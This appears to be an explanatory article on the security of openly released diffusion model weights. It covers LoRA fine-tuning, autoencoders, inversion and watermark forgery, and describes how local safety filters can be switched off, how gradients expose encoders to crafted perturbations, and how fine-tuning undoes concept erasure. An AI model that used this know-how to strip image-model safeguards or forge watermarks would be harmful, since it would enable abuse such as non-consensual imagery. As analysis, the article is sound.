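# Security implications of publicly released diffusion model weights

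## What is published when a diffusion model's weights are released?

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes pictures by removing noise. A user types a description, the software fills an array with random numbers, and the network removes the noise in small steps until the array forms a picture that matches the description. The pictures it can make depend on its weights, which are usually billions of numerical parameters set in training. Anyone with the weights, a modest amount of code, and a suitable graphics card (GPU) can run the model.

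Some developers publish their model's weights online. Anyone can then download the files and run this open-weight model on their own computer, regardless of what the licence permits. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to what is called a closed model. Customers send a prompt and receive an image, but have no direct access to the neural network that generates it.

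The main security difference between a closed model and released weights is who controls the computer that runs the model. The operator of a closed model can refuse a request, log who made it, block an account, or quickly fix a flaw for every user at once. It can do none of this with a copy that runs on someone else's computer.

### Diffusion in a few steps

Training starts with captioned pictures. For each one, the training code picks a noise level t at random and mixes that much noise into the picture. If x₀ is the picture and ε is an array of random Gaussian numbers of the same shape, the mixture is

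x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 (hardly any noise) to nearly 0 (hardly any picture) as t rises. The network receives x_t, the level t and the caption c, and outputs a guess ε_θ(x_t, t, c) at the noise. The code then adjusts the weights θ to shrink the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖², and moves on to the next picture. This turns out to be a way of learning to draw, because nobody can separate noise from bicycle in a half-ruined photograph without some grasp of what bicycles look like.

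To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise, subtracts a scaled-down version of the network's noise estimate, and repeats this at slightly lower noise levels, typically for a few dozen steps. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), from the German company Black Forest Labs, gives timings for a standard version that takes 50 steps and a faster one that takes 16. With a deterministic sampling method, the same starting noise, prompt and settings always produce the same picture. This makes it possible to run the process backwards from a finished picture and estimate the noise that would have produced it, which is called inversion.

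Whoever runs Stable Diffusion can adjust how closely the image follows the prompt. During training, its developers left out the caption for a tenth of the examples, so the network can predict the noise both with a caption (ε_c) and without one (ε_∅). When generating an image, the software computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them, using ε_∅ + s(ε_c − ε_∅) in place of a single prediction. A larger s makes the image follow the prompt more closely. The value of s is set in ordinary code outside the weights.

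Newer models often use a variant called flow matching, which mixes the picture x₀ and noise ε along a straight line, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and trains the network to predict the direction from one to the other. The security questions are much the same as for standard diffusion models.

Most of the famous open models are latent diffusion models, which add and remove noise in a compressed form of the image instead of in its pixels. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) explains that in the Stable Diffusion family, an autoencoder first compresses the image into a latent, a much smaller array of numbers. After denoising, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent back into pixels. Working on the latent takes less computation, which is a large part of why image generation could move onto home computers.

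### The contents of the download

A "model" in this field is really a folder of several networks that developers often train separately. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, gives the parts of FLUX.2, an earlier Black Forest Labs model. They are typical:

- A tokenizer and a text encoder. The tokenizer cuts the prompt into pieces, and the text encoder turns the pieces into lists of numbers that the rest of the model can use. Stable Diffusion's first versions used CLIP, a small network with 123 million parameters. FLUX.2 uses a general-purpose model from the French company Mistral.
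- The denoiser, which predicts and removes the noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.x it was a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input and then expands it again, with 860 million parameters. In FLUX.2 it is a transformer, the architecture behind chatbots.
- The autoencoder, whose encoder also handles any photograph that a user supplies for editing.
- A scheduler, which has no trained weights. It is a rule for how much noise to remove at each step.

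None of these is a safety filter. Stable Diffusion did ship with one, a separate classifier that checked each finished picture and blanked out those it flagged as sexual. Such a filter runs on the user's own computer after the decoder has produced the picture, so the user can turn it off.

Much of a release can lie outside the denoiser. The download page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-klein-4B* lists the text encoder separately, at 8.05 GB. The denoiser has about 4 billion parameters, which take up about 8 GB at the usual two bytes each. The "4B" in the model's name therefore covers only about half of what a user downloads.

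Because the parts are separate, people can combine parts from different models. The Chinese firm MiniMax built its newest image model around Qwen3-VL, a text encoder from its competitor Alibaba, according to Caijing's *MiniMax H3-Image 开源，10秒内生成4K图像* (2026), which carries the company's press text. A user can likewise substitute another decoder or text encoder, provided the arrays that pass between the parts keep their expected shape and meaning.

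One release can also contain several versions of the same network. FLUX 3 Image Klein comes as a base model for further training and as a "distilled" model that needs fewer steps. It also comes in builds with lower numerical precision. Black Forest Labs says the denoiser's weights take up 11.2 GB in a 16-bit format and 5.6 GB in an 8-bit one. A test result for one version may not hold for the others.

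Releases usually omit the training images and the full training code. An outsider can inspect every weight and still not know what data the model was trained on. Stable Diffusion was more transparent than most because its training images came from LAION, a public index of captioned images on the web.

### What licences and download gates enforce

A model is "open-weight" if the public can obtain its weights, whatever the licence allows. Programmers call something "open source" if anyone may use, study, change and redistribute it for any purpose, and many would add that an open-source model needs published training code and some account of its data. News coverage treats the two terms as interchangeable. When Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Image-2.1 in September 2026, TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) presented it as open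 source. But the German writer Patrick Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Modell-News* that Qwen had dropped Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, and he describes the model as a strong one that readers may not deploy. Qwen lists the licence for the faster Turbo version as "qwen-research" on its download page.

Licence terms vary even within one product family. Black Forest Labs released the 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 [klein] under Apache 2.0 and the 9-billion-parameter version under a non-commercial licence. As of August 2026, the licence for MiniMax's video model, H3, requires anyone in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea to get a separate agreement. H3-Image, which MiniMax derived from H3, has its own community licence.

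A licence is an agreement that a court can enforce. It works on companies, which can be identified and sued, and it can keep a commercial website from offering a model for forbidden purposes. But it doesn't change the file, so the weights work the same way for someone without a licence.

Some developers add a gate, which requires users to log in and accept the terms before downloading the model. The gate gives the developer a record of who downloaded the first copies, and it probably deters some casual users. But anyone who has downloaded the files can give them to someone else or upload them to another site without a gate. Licences and gates therefore have some effect on identifiable businesses but very little on anonymous people who intend harm, the group that matters most for abuse.

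A developer can also license weights to selected companies without releasing them publicly. Black Forest Labs announced FLUX 3.1 Image on December 3, 2026, and the public can use it only through the company's own service. The company also offers businesses a licence to FLUX weights that they can train further and run on their own infrastructure (*Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026). It knows who these licensees are and has a contract with each of them.

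### What the weights add to a customer's powers

A customer of a closed service can do a good deal of harm with prompts alone. Someone who has the weights can also do things that prompts don't allow, such as computing gradients. A gradient shows, for each number in the input, how much some measure of the output would change if that number rose slightly. Software can use gradients to find the faint change to a photograph that would most disrupt an edit, or the change to the starting noise that would move the result towards a chosen target. Without gradients, it has to guess, check the output, and guess again.

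| Ability | Customer of a closed service | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| See gradients | No, but can estimate them roughly from many outputs | Yes, exact ones for any input |
| Run inversion | Not on the operator's own model | Yes |
| Change the weights | Only if the operator sells fine-tuning, and on its terms | Yes |
| Replace parts | No | Yes, including the text encoder, the autoencoder and any filter |
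| Make unlogged queries | No | Yes |
| Keep a version the developer has withdrawn | No, access ends when the operator ends it | Yes, for as long as the files last |

With released weights, an attacker who needs 10,000 trial outputs can generate them unobserved on a home computer, whereas the operator of a paid service can see 10,000 near-identical requests from one account. The low price of paid services suggests that avoiding this scrutiny is a bigger gain than saving money. Black Forest Labs charges from $0.009 for a picture from FLUX 3 Image Klein at the lowest resolution, or about $90 for 10,000. A mid-range home card can generate the same number in about a day, at a little under nine seconds a picture.

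Black Forest Labs and MiniMax each offer a model's weights for download and also sell access to the same model as a service. The service runs other software alongside the network. In the Black Forest Labs service, for instance, this software expands short prompts and restores the unedited parts of a picture exactly. Such software can also check prompts and pictures, but it isn't included in a download of the weights.

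The access in the right-hand column also has defensive uses. Researchers need gradients and unlimited queries to audit a model for flaws and to compute protective perturbations, which are faint changes to a photograph meant to stop a diffusion model from editing it. The limits in the left-hand column don't fully protect a closed model. An attacker can develop an attack on an open-weight model, called a proxy model in this role, and then try it on the closed one in the hope that the two respond alike.

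### Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

Changing the weights has been the most widely used of the six abilities in the table. Fine-tuning means training a released model further on new data. For example, a hospital might use medical scans, and an illustrator might use her own drawings. Fine-tuning follows the procedure already described (add noise, predict it, adjust the weights), but it needs far fewer pictures because it starts from a network that can already generate images. DreamBooth, a method that researchers at Google and Boston University published in 2022, can teach a model one particular subject from a small set of photographs.

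Fine-tuning every weight takes a lot of GPU memory. The training software has to store a gradient for each weight it changes, and the usual optimisers keep two running averages per weight as well. One early project that retrained Stable Diffusion on anime drawings needed at least 30 GB of GPU memory, at a time when typical home cards had about 12 GB.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gets round most of this cost. A network's weights are organised in matrices, large tables of numbers that multiply whatever passes through them. LoRA leaves such a matrix W alone and trains a correction to it, so that the network uses

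W + BA

in place of W. Here B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one, and only their entries change during training. B normally starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before.

A matrix W with 3072 rows and 3072 columns has 9,437,184 entries, and ordinary fine-tuning would adjust all of them. A LoRA of rank 16 instead trains two smaller matrices, B (3072 by 16) and A (16 by 3072). Each has 49,152 entries, for a total of 98,304, about 1% of the number in W. Their product BA is a full 3072 by 3072 matrix, so adding it to W can change every entry, but not independently. Everything BA adds to the layer's output is a combination of 16 fixed patterns, the columns of B, and A determines how much of each pattern is added for a given input. This is often enough to teach the model a new face, object or drawing style.

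The result is a LoRA adapter, a file much smaller than the base model that adds one subject, style or ability to it. Users can weaken or strengthen an adapter by multiplying BA by a number, and they can add several to the same base. They can also compute W + BA once and save the sum as the new W. The altered model then runs as fast as the original, and the adapter no longer exists as a separate file. Black Forest Labs supported LoRA training from the day it released FLUX 3 Image Klein, and it describes the base version as built for fine-tuning. So the developers of open-weight models expect and encourage people to change the weights, which matters for any safeguard that relies on the weights staying unchanged.

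### From Stable Diffusion to the releases of late 2026

Robin Rombach and colleagues at LMU Munich and Heidelberg University published the latent diffusion design in December 2021. Stable Diffusion, the public version, followed on August 22, 2022, with computing power from Stability AI. Its best-known rivals, DALL-E and Midjourney, were available only as online services. Training had taken 150,000 GPU-hours and cost about $600,000, but anyone could download the trained model for free. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* attributes Stable Diffusion's rapid spread to its open release, its versatility and the ease of fine-tuning it.

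Later versions of Stable Diffusion were larger. Stable Diffusion XL, released in July 2023, also raised the standard image size from 512 to 1024 pixels a side. The third generation, whose version 3.5 came out in October 2024, replaced the U-Net with a transformer but still worked in latent space. By the end of 2025, the most capable open releases were too large for home computers. FLUX.2 [dev], with 32 billion parameters, needed a data-centre GPU unless the user ran a compressed version.

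By contrast, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]*, one of the small models of 2026, can generate and edit images on an ordinary gaming card. Three more open-weight models followed that year: Qwen-Image-2.1 on September 20, FLUX 3 Image Klein on October 15 and MiniMax H3-Image on November 10. Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, reports that Qwen-Image-2.1 outperformed Google's closed Nano Banana 2.0 in Alibaba's own benchmarks.

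| Model | Size of denoiser | Hardware | Latent diffusion model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x (2022) | 0.86 billion | 10 GB of GPU memory recommended, 2.4 GB with optimised code | Yes |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 32 billion | Data-centre GPU; compressed builds run on an RTX 4090 with the text encoder on another machine | Yes |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 4 or 9 billion | From 13 GB of GPU memory (Black Forest Labs) | Yes |
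| Qwen-Image-2.1 (September 2026) | 7 billion | A card like the RTX 3090, under 30 seconds a picture (Martindale) | Unconfirmed |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein (October 2026) | 5.6 billion | From 8 GB of GPU memory (Black Forest Labs) | Unconfirmed |
| MiniMax H3-Image (November 2026) | 33.1 billion | About 66 GB for the denoiser's weights at 16 bits | Yes |

The last column matters because some published attacks and defences work through the autoencoder and have no obvious target in a model without one. Caijing describes H3-Image as a 50-layer diffusion transformer with an image autoencoder. Cornelißen gives 32 transformer layers for Qwen-Image-2.1 but does not mention an autoencoder, and neither does the Black Forest Labs announcement of FLUX 3 Image Klein. Both models may well have one, but until that is confirmed, "open-weight diffusion model" is the safer description.

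The memory figure for H3-Image is 33.1 billion parameters multiplied by two bytes each, and it excludes the text encoder. Even at one byte per parameter, the denoiser alone would need 33 GB, more than an RTX 4090 has. MiniMax advertises a 4096 by 4096 picture in under ten seconds, which is not a realistic expectation for a home computer. But renting a larger GPU by the hour is cheap, so a model's size hinders a hobbyist more than a determined attacker.

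The smaller models matter more for misuse by ordinary people. FLUX 3 Image Klein runs on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, less than was recommended for Stable Diffusion in 2022. It produces 4K pictures, edits photographs, and combines up to ten reference images. In Black Forest Labs' internal comparison, it also outscored two closed models, including the company's own FLUX.2 [pro], though a developer's test of its own model is less reliable than an independent one. The company's newer FLUX 3.1 Image is not available as a free download.

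## How does the autoencoder turn a picture into a latent, and why does that matter for security?

The autoencoder, technically a variational autoencoder (VAE), is usually the smallest trained network in a latent diffusion model. Hugging Face's *FLUX.2 VAE* lists the one for FLUX.2 as a 0.31 GiB file, while the denoiser of the smaller FLUX.2 [klein] takes up about 8 GB. But every photograph the model edits first goes through the autoencoder, which also produces every picture the model makes. Developers also reuse autoencoders, so a weakness in one small file can affect many models, including closed ones.

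### Turning pixels into a latent

The encoder E turns a picture x into a latent, z = E(x), and the decoder D turns a latent back into a picture, x̂ = D(z). Developers train the two networks together so that x̂ resembles x as closely as possible. The latent holds far fewer numbers than the picture, so the encoder has to discard some detail, and with good training it discards the detail people are least likely to notice.

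Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, define a downsampling factor f, which is how many times smaller the encoder makes each side of the picture. In Stable Diffusion, f is 8. A 512 by 512 colour picture has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 786,432 values. The encoder turns it into a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, or 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. Some later models keep the same grid but store 16 numbers at each position, so the latent has 65,536 numbers, 12 times fewer than the picture. The saving in storage is about half as large, because a pixel value normally takes one byte and a latent number takes two.

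Each grid position corresponds roughly to an 8 by 8 block of pixels. Stable Diffusion represents the 192 values in that block with four numbers, although the encoder also uses the surrounding pixels to compute them. The latent therefore keeps the layout of the picture. *Generative modelling in latent space* (Dieleman, 2025) calls such latents "advanced pixels". When displayed as colours, Stable Diffusion's latents look like noisy, low-resolution pictures in the wrong colours, but a viewer can still recognise animals in them. Anyone with the decoder can turn a stored latent back into a close copy of the original, so converting pictures to latents does not anonymise them.

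Compression works because most of the information in a photograph makes no visible difference. Dieleman's example is a dog in a field. Few people would notice if every blade of grass were slightly different, but a change of the same size to the dog's eyes would be obvious. A good latent records that an area contains grass, and the decoder fills in the individual blades.

Rombach and colleagues tested how far to compress by training denoisers of about the same size with f set to values from 1 (plain pixels) to 32. They scored the results with FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Training was slow with f at 1 or 2, and at 32 the autoencoder had discarded too much information. Values from 4 to 16 worked well, and after two million training steps the FID at f = 8 was 38 points lower than with plain pixels.

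### The training losses

A loss is a number that measures how bad a network's output is, and training reduces it. Rombach and colleagues train the encoder and decoder on a sum of losses, which in simplified form is

L = L_rec + L_perc + L_adv + λ · L_KL

The reconstruction loss L_rec compares x̂ with x pixel by pixel. Training with this loss alone produces blurry pictures because, when the latent doesn't record exactly where each hair lies, a smooth average of the possibilities gives a lower loss than sharp hairs in the wrong places.

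The perceptual loss L_perc reduces the blur. The training code feeds x and x̂ to a network already trained to classify photographs, and measures how much the network's internal activations differ between the two. The usual measure, LPIPS, agrees fairly well with people's judgements of whether two pictures look alike.

The adversarial loss L_adv uses another network, a discriminator, which is trained alongside the autoencoder to distinguish patches of real photographs from patches of reconstructions. The autoencoder's loss falls when the discriminator classifies its output as real. This pushes the decoder towards realistic texture even where the latent doesn't encode the original texture. The pictures look better as a result, but sharp detail in a decoded picture isn't evidence that the original contained it.

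The last term is a light penalty on the latent's distribution. For each number in the latent, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and training uses the random value z = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution. The penalty for each number is

L_KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. If every number reached that point, the latent would be pure noise and would contain nothing about the picture. Rombach and colleagues therefore set the weight λ to about 0.000001. Dieleman argues that at such weights the penalty is too weak to give the latents a normal distribution, as people often suppose. In his view it mostly prevents extreme values, and the word "variational" survives for historical reasons. After training, software can ignore σ and use μ alone. The encoder is then deterministic: the same picture always gives the same latent.

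Developers then freeze the autoencoder, rescale its latents to a standard deviation of about 1, and train the denoiser on them. For Stable Diffusion, rescaling means multiplying the latents by 0.18215. The denoiser therefore depends on that latent format. Latents in another format would be unlike anything in its training data, and it would produce garbage.

### What the latent leaves out

Encoding a picture into a latent damages faces and small text most. In Stable Diffusion, a letter eight pixels high covers about one grid position, so the latent has roughly four numbers for its shape and colour. A 40-by-40-pixel face covers about 25 positions, so about 100 numbers replace 4,800 pixel values. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, report that encoding and decoding a small real photograph is enough to visibly distort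 details such as faces and text. They got round the problem by pasting the original pixels back over those areas. Rombach and colleagues had already warned that their autoencoders could limit tasks that need pixel accuracy.

The most direct remedy is a larger latent. In its technical report on the FLUX.2 autoencoder, Black Forest Labs compared it with two predecessors on photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection:

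| Autoencoder | Latent of a 512 by 512 picture | Reduction | PSNR (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 64 × 64 × 4 | 48 times | 25.1 | 0.95 |
| FLUX.1 | 64 × 64 × 16 | 12 times | 31.1 | 0.34 |
| FLUX.2 | 64 × 64 × 32 | 6 times | 31.5 | 0.27 |

PSNR measures pixel error in decibels. A typical pixel value is off by about 14 on a scale from 0 to 255 at 25 decibels, and by about 7 at 31 decibels.

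Reconstruction quality depends mainly on the total number of values in the latent. In tests by Rombach and colleagues, an autoencoder with f = 8 and four values per position scored 24.2 decibels. One with f = 16 and 16 values per position, which gives the same total, scored 24.1. With f = 16 and eight values per position, the score fell to 21.9. Some newer designs shrink each side by a factor of 32 or even 64, but compensate with many more values at each position.

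Black Forest Labs enlarged the latent for FLUX.1 because editing photographs requires faithful reconstructions, but a more detailed latent is harder for the denoiser to learn. Test denoisers that the company trained on FLUX.1's latents scored an FID of 10.1, compared with 7.7 for Stable Diffusion's (lower is better). For FLUX.2, the company added training that aligns the latent with a separate image-recognition model's representation of the picture's content, and the FID improved to 3.7. The company was testing its own product, but the trade-off between faithful reconstruction and ease of learning is well established.

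Newer autoencoders don't always reproduce pictures more faithfully. A representation autoencoder, or RAE, uses an existing image-recognition network as its encoder. In the same comparison, it was the easiest for a denoiser to learn from, with an FID of 3.1, but its reconstructions scored only 18.8 decibels because its encoder wasn't trained to preserve pixels. For a 256 by 256 picture, its latent has 196,608 numbers, as many as the picture has pixel values.

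Other developers have kept the latent and changed the decoder. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI trained a small diffusion model as the decoder and found that it markedly improved text and faces. *The Decoder Was Never Supposed to Be Creative* (Skelton, 2026) describes a more ambitious version from NVIDIA, called PiD. It turns the latent of a 512 by 512 picture into a 2048 by 2048 picture in about 210 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, adding detail that the latent never contained. This is fine for an invented landscape, but in an edited photograph of a real face or document, the sharpest details may be the least reliable.

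### Editing an existing picture

The simplest way to edit a photograph with a latent diffusion model has four steps:

1. The encoder turns the photograph into a latent, z₀ = E(x).
2. The software mixes noise into z₀ up to a chosen level t, by the same formula as in training, to get z_t.
3. The denoiser removes the noise under a new prompt.
4. The decoder turns the result into a picture.

The choice of t determines how much of the photograph the edit keeps. If ᾱ_t is 0.9, the software multiplies the latent by 0.95 and the noise by 0.32, and the edit keeps the layout and most of the detail. If ᾱ_t is 0.1, it multiplies the latent by 0.32 and the noise by 0.95. Little remains except rough shapes and colours, and the prompt determines the rest. Noise hides fine detail first because fine detail makes up only a small part of the signal.

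Masked editing, also known as inpainting, changes only a region that the user marks. An ordinary denoiser can do this if, after each step, the software overwrites the latent outside the mask with the original latent plus the right amount of noise. Rombach and colleagues instead trained a special denoiser that receives the mask and the latent of the masked picture as extra inputs. They showed people a real photograph next to a version in which the model had filled in a region, and asked which was better. People chose the model's version 21% of the time, compared with 13.6% for LaMa, a specialised inpainting system. A score of 50% would mean that people had no preference. Those results date from 2021, and today's models are much better.

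Each position in the latent grid covers an 8-by-8 block of pixels, so masks are coarse. The decoder also redraws the whole picture, including the parts outside the mask. Well-designed software therefore pastes the original pixels back over those parts, so only the edited region of the finished file comes from the decoder.

In reference-based editing, the encoder turns each reference picture into a latent, and the software places these clean latents beside a latent of pure noise. The denoiser starts from that noise rather than from a noisy copy of the photograph, and it can draw on the references at every step. A user can ask for the same person in a different room, or for the jacket in one picture on the person in another. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025), all versions of that model can edit this way, with up to ten references at once. This method needs no training, so a user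 with a single photograph can make some images that used to require a LoRA adapter and a set of pictures.

Some editors also pass the reference picture to a vision-language model, a network that interprets pictures and text together. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit, from 2025, uses the vision-language model to capture what the picture shows and the autoencoder to capture how it looks.

### Running the process backwards

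Müller and colleagues give the equations for inversion, which estimates a picture's starting noise. They use DDIM, a common deterministic sampling method. Each step of ordinary generation first uses the denoiser's noise estimate ε_θ to guess the clean latent:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(z_t, t, c)) / √ᾱ_t

It then mixes the same noise estimate back in at a slightly lower level:

z_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · ẑ₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε_θ(z_t, t, c)

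Inversion begins with z₀ = E(x) and mixes the noise back in at a slightly higher level instead:

z_{t+1} = √ᾱ_{t+1} · ẑ₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_{t+1}) · ε_θ(z_t, t, c)

This only approximately undoes a generation step. An exact reversal would need the denoiser's estimate at z_{t+1}, which is not yet known, so the software uses the estimate at z_t instead. The two are close if the steps are small. In flow matching, generation subtracts a small multiple of the predicted direction and inversion adds one back, and the error has the same source.

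A toy example with a single number shows how the error builds up. Suppose generation takes ten steps and each step subtracts 10% of the current value. Starting from 1, it ends at 0.349. Inversion adds 10% of the current value ten times and reaches 0.904 instead of 1. With a hundred steps of 1% each, inversion gets back to 0.990. Another method, which needs more computation, repeats each inversion step, feeding the latest estimate of z_{t+1} to the denoiser until the estimate stops changing.

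Inversion has further sources of error in practice. The encoder and decoder are not exact inverses, so encoding a generated picture does not quite recover the latent it came from. Someone may also have cropped or compressed the picture after it was generated. The original prompt c is usually unknown too, although inversion often works tolerably without it.

A rough estimate of the starting noise is enough for many purposes. An editor can invert a photograph and then denoise the result under a new prompt, which usually preserves the layout better than starting from fresh random noise. A semantic watermark is embedded in the starting noise, and a detector can find it if the recovered pattern matches the mark better than chance would allow. This tolerance for error also helps forgers, who can estimate the noise with an unrelated model's encoder and denoiser.

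### What the encoder exposes

All of these editing methods, as well as inversion and fine-tuning, use the encoder to turn pictures into latents. A change to a photograph that corrupts its latent could therefore interfere with several kinds of misuse at once, and many protective perturbations rely on this.

The encoder processes only the photographs someone supplies. A text prompt for a well-known person can produce a likeness without using the encoder, and someone who downloads a finished LoRA adapter of a person needs no photographs of them. If an image-editing model also uses a vision-language model, corrupting the latent doesn't stop it from getting information about the photograph that way.

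The encoder is also differentiable, which means that software can calculate how much each number in the latent would change if a given pixel value changed slightly. For a faint change δ to the picture,

E(x + δ) ≈ E(x) + Jδ

where J is a matrix of these sensitivities. For a 512 by 512 picture and Stable Diffusion's latent, J would have 12.9 billion entries, but the software never has to write it out. It can compute the gradient of a single score, such as the distance between E(x + δ) and some chosen latent, in one pass forwards and one pass backwards through the network.

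With that gradient, someone who holds the encoder can search for a δ that is hard to see but moves the latent a long way. Random noise of the same strength has much less effect because it isn't concentrated on the changes the encoder is most sensitive to. The search also takes fairly little compute. One of the f = 8 autoencoders that Rombach and colleagues trained has 68 million parameters, and encoding a picture takes a single run. By contrast, computing a gradient through a complete edit means going dozens of times through a denoiser with billions of parameters.

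### What the decoder leaves behind

A latent diffusion model's decoder produces every picture the model generates. In Stable Diffusion, 16,384 numbers determine all 786,432 pixel values, so the decoder can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. It cannot exactly reproduce most real photographs, so encoding and decoding a photograph usually replaces it with a similar picture that the decoder can produce. A generated picture changes less because it already came from the decoder. *AEROBLADE* (Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, 2024) uses this difference to detect generated pictures.

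The decoder leaves the trace regardless of what the picture shows, so a genuine photograph that someone has encoded and decoded without editing should carry it too. Someone who holds the weights can change the trace by using another decoder. The trace probably also gets fainter as autoencoders improve, since a larger latent reproduces real photographs more accurately.

### Autoencoders that many models share

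Rombach and colleagues intended people to reuse their autoencoders. They report that training one with f = 8 took 66 days of computing on a single V100, an older data-centre GPU, and that training a denoiser for the same latent size took 79 days. A developer who starts from an existing autoencoder can skip the first of these steps. People who fine-tune Stable Diffusion or make a LoRA adapter for it generally keep its autoencoder too.

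OpenAI also built DALL-E 3, a closed model released in 2023, on the latent space of an autoencoder that Rombach and colleagues had published. OpenAI trained its own decoder and later released it. Hugging Face's manual includes an example that uses this decoder with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is possible only because the two models share a latent format.

In a more recent case, Black Forest Labs released the FLUX.2 autoencoder in November 2025 under Apache 2.0, separately from the large [dev] denoiser, which companies must buy a licence to use commercially. The company describes the autoencoder as the foundation of all FLUX.2 models, including [pro] and [flex], which customers can reach only through online services.

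Outsiders normally can't get exact gradients from a closed model, but they can for the encoder of FLUX.2 [pro] if the company's servers run the published file. Anyone could then calculate which latent a photograph will have inside [pro], and which pixel changes would move that latent the most. Outsiders still lack the [pro] denoiser, so they can't run inversion on it or predict exactly how an edit will turn out. But they can use [dev] or [klein] as a proxy that shares the target's encoder, which should make attacks and defences transfer more reliably.

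Midjourney is a closed service, but its versions 4, 5 and 5.1 very probably used the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 2 or a close relative. Ricker and colleagues passed 1,000 pictures from each version through three public autoencoders, and the one from Stable Diffusion 2 reconstructed at least 99.5% of each set more accurately than the other two did. When they ran the same test on pictures from models whose autoencoders they knew, the correct one came first every time. With only three candidates, a model that merely resembled Stable Diffusion 2 might also produce the Midjourney result, but the method separated Midjourney's pictures from real photographs as well as it did Stable Diffusion 2.1's. The tested versions date from 2022 and 2023, and Midjourney may have changed its design since.

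Other cases may never become public. The notice requirements in Apache 2.0 apply to people who distribute the software, so a company that runs the FLUX.2 autoencoder only on its own servers has no duty under the licence to tell its customers.

Copies have also spread beyond Black Forest Labs' control. ostris hosts the autoencoder by itself in *flux2_vae* so that people can use it in training. The copy behind the Hugging Face page serves both [dev] and [klein]. It exists so that the program Unsloth Studio will keep working if someone renames or takes down the version it used before.

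A flaw in a shared encoder is hard to fix because existing denoisers and LoRA adapters would not work with a new encoder that used a different latent format. A compatible fix would have to give ordinary pictures nearly the same latents as before while reacting less to faint changes. Outsiders can build compatible parts. For example, Hugging Face's *Tiny AutoEncoder for FLUX.2* provides a small encoder and decoder that write and read FLUX.2 latents. This also makes protective perturbations less reliable, because one that works against the official encoder may fail against a substitute.

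Developers do change the latent format between model generations. Black Forest Labs retrained its latent space from scratch for FLUX.2. The Decoder reports that FLUX 3 has dedicated encoders and decoders for images, video and audio that convert them to and from a shared internal representation. FLUX 3 Image Klein therefore probably has an image encoder too, but it may not respond to pixel changes the way FLUX.2's does. Someone who protected a photograph against FLUX.2 in 2025 can't assume that the protection works against FLUX 3, and can't add new protection to copies that other people have already saved.

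## Which safeguards survive once the weights are public?

A developer can place a safeguard in the licence, in software that runs beside the model, or in the weights themselves. Each takes more work to remove than the one before, but no known safeguard is permanent. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. The useful measure is therefore tamper resistance, the degree to which a property of a model survives deliberate changes to its weights. A claim of tamper resistance means little without an attack budget, which is the number of pictures and training steps the attacker had.

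### Licences and filters

Black Forest Labs requires anyone who uses FLUX.2 [dev] under its non-commercial licence to run filters or review the pictures by hand, and says it may check known deployers at random. This gives an organisation that runs the model openly a reason to keep the filter on, but a private user can switch it off.

Stable Diffusion 1.0 came out in 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and a filter, after a beta test. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, judge that none of these safeguards was a substantial barrier to making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The beta test might have helped, since a developer can still change a model at that stage, but they found no report that the testers had looked for this risk.

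### Retraining a model to avoid a concept

Concept erasure changes the weights, so there is no separate part to switch off. One of the most widely tested methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) from 2023, reverses the guidance that normally pushes a picture towards its caption. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. For captions that name the unwanted concept, the second copy learns to predict

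ε_∅ − η(ε_c − ε_∅)

where ε_c and ε_∅ are the frozen copy's noise predictions with and without the caption, and η sets the strength. Because of the minus sign, a prompt for the concept now steers the picture away from it.

Other methods achieve a similar result. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) uses a formula to edit the layers through which the prompt influences the picture, so that the words for one concept act like the words for another. Gradient ascent trains the model to increase its error on pictures of the concept. The task-vector method first fine-tunes the model to generate the concept better, which changes the weights from θ to θ_c, and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction, to θ − λ(θ_c − θ).

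*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) sorts concept-erasure methods into two groups. Avoidance methods, such as ESD and UCE, redirect the prompt but may leave the model able to draw the concept. Destruction methods, such as gradient ascent and task vectors, make pictures of the concept unlikely whatever the input. Testing a model with an ordinary prompt doesn't reveal which kind was used, because in both cases the model produces a coherent picture of something else.

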